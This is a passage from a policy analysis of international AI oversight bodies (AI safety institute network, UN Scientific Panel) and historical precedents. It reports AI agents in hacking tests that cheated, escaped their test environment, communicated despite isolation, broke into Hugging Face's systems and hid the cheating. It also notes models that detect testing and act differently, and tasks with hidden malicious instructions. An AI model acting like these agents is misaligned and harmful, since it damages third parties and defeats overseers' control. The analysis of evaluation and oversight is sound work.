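| February 2025 | Singapore and Britain, with some runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking challenges for Mistral Large only |
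| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, the EU, Australia, France, South Korea | Two main models for each of two sets of tasks, all unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges |

The most useful result of the first test was that three institutes got different scores for the same model. They gave it the same school mathematics problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

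In the reading test, the teams deliberately gave the same model different amounts of help. Britain and Singapore gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. Each score correctly measured how well the model did with the help it was given.

In the second test, Singapore led the work on languages. It tested two models with requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and reviewers who knew each language then checked the grades. The reviewers judged the two models' answers acceptable 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time on average. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but on privacy they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

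The automated grader was less reliable than the averages suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed most often because the grader accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Some test questions also did not suit every country. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that a question about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was pointless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired in 2016.

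The third and largest test involved agents, which can use software tools and act in several steps. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. On average, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller one about 23 per cent, much lower than the pass rates of chat models in the second test.

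An agent failed a test if it did something dangerous, but also if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools, so those pass rates do not measure safety alone. In English, the agents could not carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Both models did better in Farsi than in English at some tasks with hidden instructions, apparently because they were worse at following those instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved, but a reviewer who saw only the pass rate would conclude the opposite.

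Some agents also appeared to realise that the situation was artificial, and one produced false personal data while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends more realistic tools, partly for this reason.

Britain led the hacking part of the third test, in which three institutes varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The test environment had faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The written results also need checking. In the detailed analysis, more random output reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged, but the closing summary switches the two models.

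*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint tests. The Network has published guidance since July 2025, but it has apparently published no new test results for over a year. AI agents have become far more capable in that time.

### Why a review needs an agreed measurement

Suppose a company had promised to hold back any model that scored above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill. If three institutes tested a model and got the same scores as in the 2024 reading test, releasing it would break the promise according to the American score but not the British or Singaporean ones. The argument would then be about the wording of instructions, and the company could cite whichever result it preferred.

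The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with surplus weapons, and their commission worked out detailed procedures for dismantling them. For AI, the equivalent is agreeing on which tasks to use, how much help to give the model, how long to let it work and who grades the answers. The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers much of this. It is probably the most useful document any of the three bodies has produced for a future review, though it covers automated tests of models and leaves much of the harder work on agents for later.

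A review needs commitments to check companies against, as well as good measurement. Before the San Francisco launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that members seek consensus on some safety practices, particularly safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will watch for and what it will do if a model develops them. Many companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. An institute with an agreed test could check whether a model had reached a company's own threshold, and then whether the company had taken the steps it promised. This would come close to a review without a new treaty, but the Network's guidance has covered only methods and does not judge whether companies follow their frameworks.

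### Access that companies can withdraw

The weakest point in the case for the Network is that companies can refuse to let it test their unreleased models. The first two joint tests used only open-weight models, so they did not show whether a company would give ten governments access to an unreleased one at once. CAISI's agreements with companies involve only the US government. A company might reasonably trust that government with a model but not want nine other states to have it, especially if the tests could reveal how to misuse it.

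AI companies became more willing to accept outside scrutiny in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, and several of their heads called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to examine serious incidents and the companies' safety practices as well as the models, to keep control of what they publish, and to take no payment that depends on the findings.

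This would be closer to reviewing conduct than anything the Network does. But the evaluators would be private organisations, and the companies would still decide whether to let them in. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the further question of how to ensure the results are useful once evaluators have access. The Network's guidance could help, because it addresses outside evaluators. If the evaluators all used its methods, a government could at least compare their findings.

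### Who is missing, and who does the testing

China was not among the Network's ten members in July 2026. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI governance bodies and agreements on the breadth of their membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The UN bodies got 1, and the Network got 0.25, the lowest score. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the Network's low score seems fair.

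Members can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking Beijing. But China would have little reason to accept an unwelcome result from a group it does not belong to. It also has its own evaluators. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. If that initiative and the Network settle on different methods, the two sides could end up arguing over whose test to accept rather than over the danger a model poses.

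American involvement has been uneven. The United States helped lead the first joint test, contributed analysis to the second and did not take part in the third, although the third used hacking challenges that CAISI had adapted. The June 2026 executive order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of its access scheme and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a consultative role. But the United States remains involved in the Network. NIST itself announced the February 2026 list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the Network wrote its guidance to complement a NIST document. The US government evidently finds work on measurement easier to accept than a UN body.

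Members also play unequal parts in the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues coded each institute's role and found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models. For the third test, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. National income does not fully explain the pattern, because there is no record of Canada, a high-income country, running a model in any of the tests. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

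The division of work matters for accuracy, because the automated graders in the third test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya did not control the grading software, so the people best placed to notice grading errors in those languages had the least power to correct them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test.

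### Nothing follows from a bad result

The Network's account of its second test, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns that the results do not indicate whether any system is safe or suitable for release. The full report names the two models without linking them to their scores, and the report on the third test does not name its models. Anonymity makes sense in research on methods, where a developer might otherwise contest every number, but it rules out review because nobody can ask a company about a result that is not attached to its name.

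No member has promised to act on what a joint test finds, either. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The joint tests informed decisions about future tests. A member could use the results for other decisions under its own law, and the European Commission is best placed to do so. The Network as a whole could begin with a smaller commitment, such as a promise by members to tell the developer and each other when a test reveals a serious danger, and to record whether the developer replied. This would be a modest consultative function, and ten governments could agree on it without the General Assembly.

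### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit, Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Independent experts write it and decide what it says, with comments from a panel of advisers nominated by about 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. China nominated an adviser for the first full edition, in January 2025, so the report has drawn on a wider group of countries than the Network.

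The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the safety report with achieving a lot quickly, but noted its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short initial mandate. The UN Panel does not have the first two limits. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers opportunities, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and its members come from every UN region.

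The two reports overlap a good deal. Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarise noticed that both cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and effects on people's autonomy. Both also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release, which is the Network's subject. Bengio's part in both reports makes it easier to avoid contradictions and duplicated work, but it also means that governments should not treat agreement between them as fully independent confirmation.

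The safety report could sensibly provide the detailed technical assessment of frontier AI, and the Panel could draw on it for a wider audience. The Panel's mandate to analyse existing research already permits this. Neither report involves testing models or checking whether companies have kept their promises, so combining them would give a better account of the evidence but would not create a review function.

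### Linking the Network to the UN

Proposals to connect the institutes with the UN predate the Panel. In 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, doubted that a UN body modelled on the climate panel would suit such a fast-changing technology. It suggested that the UN might do better to convene the AI safety institutes, promote research and share best practice. The next year, the International Chamber of Commerce proposed in its comments on the zero draft that the Panel collate information from bodies such as the OECD and the institutes.

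The chamber's idea needs no further decision, because the Panel can already cite anything the institutes publish. The Panel would benefit more if the institutes published named results. The Royal Society's idea is harder to carry out now that the Network exists. If the UN convened the institutes formally, China could take part and countries without an institute would have a say in what to test. But the United States accepts the Network and rejects UN authority over AI, so it might leave, and the Network would lose the institute that has agreements with five leading developers. The loss of American participation would probably outweigh the benefits of a formal link.

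An informal link seems more workable. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs could invite the Network to present its methods in New York in May 2027, and delegations could say which languages and risks they want the next joint test to cover. A country without an institute could raise a concern about a model, and a Network member could offer to test it and publish the result. For an open-weight model, the member would not need the developer's permission. Nobody would have to act on the result, but the country would have an answer from someone other than the developer.

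## Can the Panel carry authority without government approval or access to company data?

Governments arguing about an AI accident first need an account of the facts that most of them accept. Optimists expect the Panel to provide one. Sceptics doubt that it can, because governments do not approve its reports and companies do not have to give it any information.

António Guterres called the Panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that such a body must be independent of both governments and industry. The Panel has a good deal of independence from governments, but independence from industry is harder to achieve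 because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models.

### Forty experts and three months of work

The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them over American objections. The members' backgrounds include universities, companies, civil society and government (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Panel Members*). Guterres said their work would let every country take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

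Under the UN's rules for outside experts, each member has promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source" when doing the Panel's work. For members who work at a technology company, "other source" includes their employer.

The members published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of mostly online work. They relied on what others had published, and the report lists 386 references.

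### What the July report found

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Tests stop being useful when every leading model gets nearly full marks, and some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

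Much of the report is about who has the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Speakers of most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages benefit little from the technology. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, once turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in information for patients about the intravenous drugs they had received.

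The findings on work are more mixed. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

The Panel's most important finding for a future review is that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It said that without the kind of independent testing required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel is in a weaker position than the government experts at the American and British institutes, who at least test models themselves.

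The Panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include AI's effect on the whole economy, its environmental impact, how much it would help non-state groups in practice to make biological or chemical weapons, and whether governance works. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure their own effects. A reviewer could therefore show that a company had kept its promise, but not that this had made anyone safer.

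### What "broad consensus" means

According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". This is hard to reconcile with Maria Ressa's statement to the Geneva meeting that the report contains the minimum all 40 members accept. Perhaps all 40 accept the main findings and some doubt details, but the Panel hasn't published the threshold it used for agreement.

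Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's job is to document disagreement as well as agreement, and that the report plays down the disagreement. They want competing views presented side by side, with standard terms for the strength of the evidence. The report does mention some disputes, such as the wide range of productivity forecasts. But the critics are right that a reader cannot tell whether 39 members supported a sentence or only 25.

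At the end of the report, the Panel says it will take the results of the Dialogue into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but it doesn't suggest any. Elsewhere the report describes a permanent UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option", which is about as close to a recommendation as the Panel's mandate allows. The offer to take on new tasks could be important, because governments' requests are one of the ways climate science reached treaty negotiations.

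### What approval buys the climate panel

Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because they approve it by consensus, a delegation that later disputes a finding is disputing a text its own government accepted. Negotiators can then debate what to do about the problem rather than whether it exists.

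The IPCC published its first report in 1990. Governments opened negotiations on a climate convention within months and signed it in 1992. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, and the Agreement's five-yearly stocktake of progress draws on IPCC reports. Governments therefore had treaty processes in which to use the reports. The AI Panel reports to a two-day meeting that negotiates no treaty, and government approval would not change that.

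Government approval also protects a report less than one might expect. The IPCC, whose members are governments, approved the summary of its 1.5-degree report in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, four of those members (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) would not let the conference "welcome" the report, so it welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

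Assessments that need government approval are slow. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and the equivalent biodiversity body's at three. The long cycles allow several rounds of checking, which the AI Panel's thematic briefs don't get. But on a six-year cycle, an AI assessment that scientists began in January 2025, when the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 19 per cent, would reach governments in 2031. By then, hardly any of its findings on capabilities would be current enough to be worth approving.

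Line-by-line government approval can also weaken a report's wording. In 2014, governments approving an IPCC summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the full report. Governments reviewing a text on AI this way would probably have had similar trouble agreeing on the figures on American and Chinese computing power, or on the Panel's warning that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture".

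Experts can also be cautious without government involvement. The preliminary report describes voice clones of "a sitting Head of State" that told voters to stay away from a primary election, but does not name the country. It also mentions that a court annulled a presidential election after online interference, but names the country, Romania, only in a footnote and does not name the social media platform involved. The September brief departed from this practice by naming OpenAI in its title.

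The Panel seems better off without line-by-line approval. Its reports will carry less weight in negotiations, but none are under way, and speed matters more for AI than for climate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for short, ad hoc reports. Each working group would release a preliminary draft as soon as it had approved the text, and a final version would follow consultation with the main committee. The Panel does something similar when it publishes a brief as an "advance unedited version" and updates it later.

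If governments want a closer connection, they could set the Panel a question, as they did with the IPCC in 2015, and leave the answer to the experts. The Panel has offered to take on new tasks, so this would be easy to propose.

### Ties to technology companies and donors

Four of the Panel's members work for large American technology companies. Oweke notes that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. The worry is that these members will go easy on their employers, or on the industry, perhaps without noticing.

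There are reasonable replies to this objection. The four members from industry cannot outvote the other 36, and they have promised to take no instructions from their employers. A panel with nobody from industry would also know less about how companies build frontier AI. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a briefing held before the first report, a UN official told reporters that the Panel would exchange information with private laboratories while applying safeguards against conflicts of interest.

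The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* set out a stricter design. It would have kept people with direct industry ties off the main committee and allowed no more than three of them in each working group. The Panel would still have had their expertise, but company employees would have found it harder to shape its overall conclusions.

The replies would be more convincing if outsiders could check them. Members have to declare their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations and no published amounts or conditions for the donations from three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings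 and reports. The IPCC is less open than either because it keeps its declarations confidential, although a standing committee reviews them.

Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed in one sentence that it has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network. Disclosures this short would take the Panel very little effort, and it could start making them without asking the Assembly.

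The question became more pressing on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not mean admitting that it changed a finding. The brief is poor evidence of favouritism towards OpenAI, since its immediate lesson was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. Still, the founding resolution has no rule on when a member must step aside. If the Panel cannot say who helped draft a passage about a company and what ties they had, it is asking readers to trust it just as companies ask the public to trust their own safety tests.

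Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about capabilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. This is partly unfair, because the Panel's main chart of benchmark results uses data from Epoch AI, a research group outside the companies. A stronger objection is that the Panel doesn't explain how much it discounts a company's own figures. It could add that explanation to its next annual report, due for the Dialogue in May 2027.

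### A definition of AI without developers

The report's definition of AI has caused a separate dispute. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, July 2026) compared it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used the revised wording but described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

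Salvaggio argues that the definition leaves out who is responsible, and that governments that adopt it will do the same. He links the wording to Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect, and thinks such warnings help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

The argument about the definition is better than the one about advertising. Whether a warning is useful advertising has no bearing on whether it is true, and 39 people besides Bengio put their names to the report. The definition does leave out who sets the objectives, but the same report identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm from AI-made persuasion, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The EU's definition leaves this out too, yet other articles of the AI Act place duties on the companies that provide AI systems.

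So the flawed wording matters little in a scientific report but would matter more in an agreement. If diplomats copied it into the "common understandings" of 2027 without any text on developers' duties, a company could argue that nobody had agreed who should be responsible for its models. Adding a few words about the people who build and deploy AI would fix this.

### How the facts about Hugging Face came out

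The Panel's brief of 21 September 2026 shows what it can do with a case that depends on company data. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on hacking problems, some of which were possibly unsolvable. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They got out of their test environment, communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in that attack, and no human directed the individual steps.

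The public learned about this in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken in and reached some internal data and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline of about 17,600 automated actions |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had worked together, and the activity behind the breach began in May |
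| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page account of what happened and what it had changed |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations | A 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July |
| 11 September | OpenAI | An earlier attack by its agents on another software service |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from end to end. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion, the public might have learned of it much later.

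The only independent investigation is the one by METR and Redwood, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and limited the investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

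METR called this access an excellent precedent, and by industry standards it was. But the best outside evidence covers only one week, which the company under investigation chose. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside the assignment and still has no independent account.

### What the Panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together that summer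 in a real system.

The Panel was careful not to overstate the evidence and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. But it concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". It made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks.

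In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, three of the Umeå researchers argue that the Panel wrongly blamed the system for doing what OpenAI had built it to do (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They also object to attributing motives to software, as in the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. And they think the Panel was too quick to list the difficulties of civil liability, which would make a company pay for harm without anyone having to determine its agents' motives.

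The charge that the Panel ignored the company's conduct is too strong. The Panel had anticipated part of this criticism, explaining in a note in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. It also told the press that neglected cybersecurity was the "default interpretation" of the incident.

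Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why they went to such lengths to hide the cheating. The critics say the set-up of the test made this the obvious route, while the Panel has the graver concern that training had given the agents goals of their own. These explanations overlap, since OpenAI chose both the test and the training, but they lead to different remedies. Better test design might be enough if the critics are right, but if the Panel is right, the same behaviour could return in a well-designed test.

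### What a right to ask would have added

The instructions that OpenAI gave the agents bear on this dispute, but OpenAI's report leaves them out, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about this. Three weeks earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had explained that seeing the prompts would help to separate what a model did of its own accord from what followed from poorly specified human instructions.

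Suppose the Panel had had a recognised right to request clarification. It could have sent OpenAI a short letter in August with questions like these:

- What exactly did the instructions tell the agents to do, and what did they forbid?
- What happened between May and 7 July, and after 13 July?
- Have your agents entered any other organisation's systems?

OpenAI could have answered all of them without giving anyone access to a model. An answer to the last question would have been particularly useful, because a full list of incidents would have helped the Panel judge whether the Hugging Face incident was isolated or the worst case of a recurring problem. OpenAI did not confirm the earlier attack, on a service called RubyGems, until 11 September, ten days before the Panel published. It said its agents had carried out only "benign tasks". A week before that confirmation, according to 80,000 Hours,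 outside researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June.

A letter would not have established why the agents behaved as they did. To find out, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Panel's 40 part-time experts have no laboratory and could not do this verification themselves, but they could ask a government institute or a group like METR to do it, if the company agreed.

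OpenAI might not have answered the letter fully, judging by its reply to American lawmakers. Thirty House Democrats sent the company 23 questions on 10 August. On 2 September Greg Casar, who led the group, called the reply "insufficient" and set a deadline of 15 September for full answers, including the logs. Congress has the power to regulate OpenAI, so a UN panel could easily get a worse reply than its members did.

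The Panel may already put questions to a company informally, but a company that ignores them has only declined an informal approach. If the Panel had a recognised right to ask, a company that stayed silent would be failing to give answers that governments had agreed it should give. With such a right, the brief could have listed the three questions and recorded which ones OpenAI did not answer. It would also have been fairer to OpenAI, which would have had a formal chance to correct mistakes before publication.

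### Is an incident brief a step towards review?

The brief is still an assessment of evidence. A reviewer would have checked whether OpenAI had kept to a specific commitment, such as its published framework for handling dangerous capabilities. A reviewer would also check later whether the promised fixes had worked. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and the isolation of models under test, but the Panel has no mandate to inspect these changes.

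Even so, it is a small step towards review, because it set a precedent. Less than ten weeks after Hugging Face's first disclosure, a UN body had published findings about an accident at a named company. No government had to approve them, and any delegation can quote them at the next Dialogue. If the Panel does the same after the next serious accident, and asks the same questions each time, governments will be able to compare companies. Those findings would also be useful to a reviewer, if the Assembly ever appoints one.

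A serious weakness of this method is that it depends on public disclosure. The Panel could write about Hugging Face because the case was unusually well documented. The victim was an AI company that used AI to detect the intruder and published what it found, and OpenAI gave outsiders access. A less capable victim might never have noticed the intrusion, and a more secretive developer would have left the Panel with almost no information. If the Panel writes only about incidents with a good public record, the companies that disclose the most will attract the most criticism, and others will learn to disclose less.

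In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, which suggests how much could go unexamined. A common reporting format would reduce the problem, because thin reports would stand out. After finding that the level of detail varied from one incident to the next, the Institute for Security and Technology asked in August what a standard disclosure should contain. It judged the report by Britain's AI Security Institute on its own accident the most comprehensive, so governments have at least one decent example to follow.

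The Panel's next brief, in November 2026, needed much less from companies. It covered how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can benefit without developing frontier models, and that AI for specific tasks in health and agriculture already has documented benefits. It also found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data, and that countries can check this themselves using test sets written with native speakers.

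A health ministry can act on these findings without having to ask OpenAI anything. Most governments will probably find this kind of brief the more useful of the two, and it gives them a reason to appoint new members when the current terms end in 2029. The incident briefs may depend on that goodwill, since they are the most likely to annoy governments that want to protect their AI companies.

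## Have bodies created only to talk gained powers before?

Optimists think the Panel and the Dialogue could gradually gain powers, while sceptics think they will only ever write reports and hold discussions. The UN has precedents for both. The Commission on Human Rights once said it had no power to act on complaints, but it later investigated governments. The Internet Governance Forum met for almost twenty years and became permanent without gaining authority over anyone. Whether a body gains powers seems to depend more on who must agree to the change than on how long the body has been meeting.

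### From "no power" to a review of every state

In August 1947 the UN's Economic and Social Council approved a statement that its Commission on Human Rights had "no power to take any action in regard to any complaints", according to the Commission's *Report by the Secretary-General on the Present Situation with Regard to Communications* (1949). People still sent complaints. According to Tardu (1980), in *United Nations Response to Gross Violations of Human Rights*, officials put letters that accused a government on a confidential list, and the Commission looked at the list in a private meeting and merely noted receiving it.

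Tardu, a UN human rights official writing in a personal capacity, dates the change to 1965. Newly independent countries wanted the UN to act against racism and colonialism, and now had the votes to push for it. The Council adopted one complaint procedure in June 1967 and a second, known as the 1503 procedure, in May 1970. The 1970 vote was 14 to 7 with 6 abstentions. Bulgaria and Sudan had tried to postpone the matter and failed only because a committee vote was tied at 12 to 12.

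The Commission first used the 1503 procedure in 1972. Officials sent each complaint to the accused government for comment. Up to five experts then sorted the complaints and replies, and passed the serious ones to a body of 26 experts who, like the Panel's members, served in a personal capacity. Cases that showed a consistent pattern of gross violations went to the Commission, whose members were governments. The procedure was consultative, but it favored the accused state, which learned of each decision and could veto an investigation. The person who had complained usually received only an acknowledgement.

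The Commission could also publicise a case, as it did with Equatorial Guinea. A human rights federation first complained about the country in November 1974, and the government denied everything. In 1977 and 1978 the Commission asked for confidential contacts, got no useful reply and warned that it would go public. In March 1979 it made the case public and voted 20 to 3 to authorise an investigator to study the situation. The regime fell later that year, and its successor let the investigator in. The AI bodies currently cannot impose any such consequence on a government that fails to answer them.

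The Commission later appointed many more investigators. Towards the end of its life, CRIN, a children's rights organisation, counted 14 mandates on particular countries and 22 on themes. In 2006 the General Assembly replaced the Commission with the Human Rights Council, although the United States voted against, and told the Council to review every state periodically. Governments were still negotiating how to do this in April 2007, according to *Main mechanisms of the Human Rights Council*, and the first reviews took place in 2008. The 1503 procedure had come 23 years after the "no power" statement, and universal review came 61 years after it.

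### Seismologists who tested a system before there was a treaty

To verify a ban on nuclear tests, countries must be able to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958 British delegates in Geneva proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. Nobody built that network. On 22 July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect and identify seismic events together. According to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group was meant to make it easier to verify a comprehensive test ban, which did not yet exist.

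By the late 1960s seismologists could already detect tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Countries still lacked a shared system, and much of the group's work was on practical details such as how to send readings between countries, how data centres should operate, and what each participant should do in a worldwide exercise. The group ran three global trials. According to *GSETT 3*, the planners of the last one called it an "operationally realistic test" of collecting, distributing and processing data quickly. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) drew lessons from that trial while governments were still negotiating the treaty.

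The United States signed the treaty in September 1996, according to the National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996). The planned monitoring system combined seismic stations with sensors for radioactivity and for sound in the air and sea. NTI, which researches nuclear and biological threats, notes that the treaty links this system to a consultation and clarification process for possible cheating. A government could therefore ask about an odd signal, as the two sides could in the Standing Consultative Commission.

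The experts' group itself never gained any power. After twenty years, a new organisation took over its work. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary throughout, later worked on verification for the new organisation until 2016, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian institute he used to direct. Good technical preparation produced a working monitoring system, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

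The seismologists are the closest precedent for the Network of AI institutes, which has also run three joint trials and found practical faults in its methods. But the seismologists' purpose was to verify a treaty, and they came from both sides of the Cold War, whereas the Network is not working towards a treaty and has no Chinese member.

### Permanent talks on cyberspace

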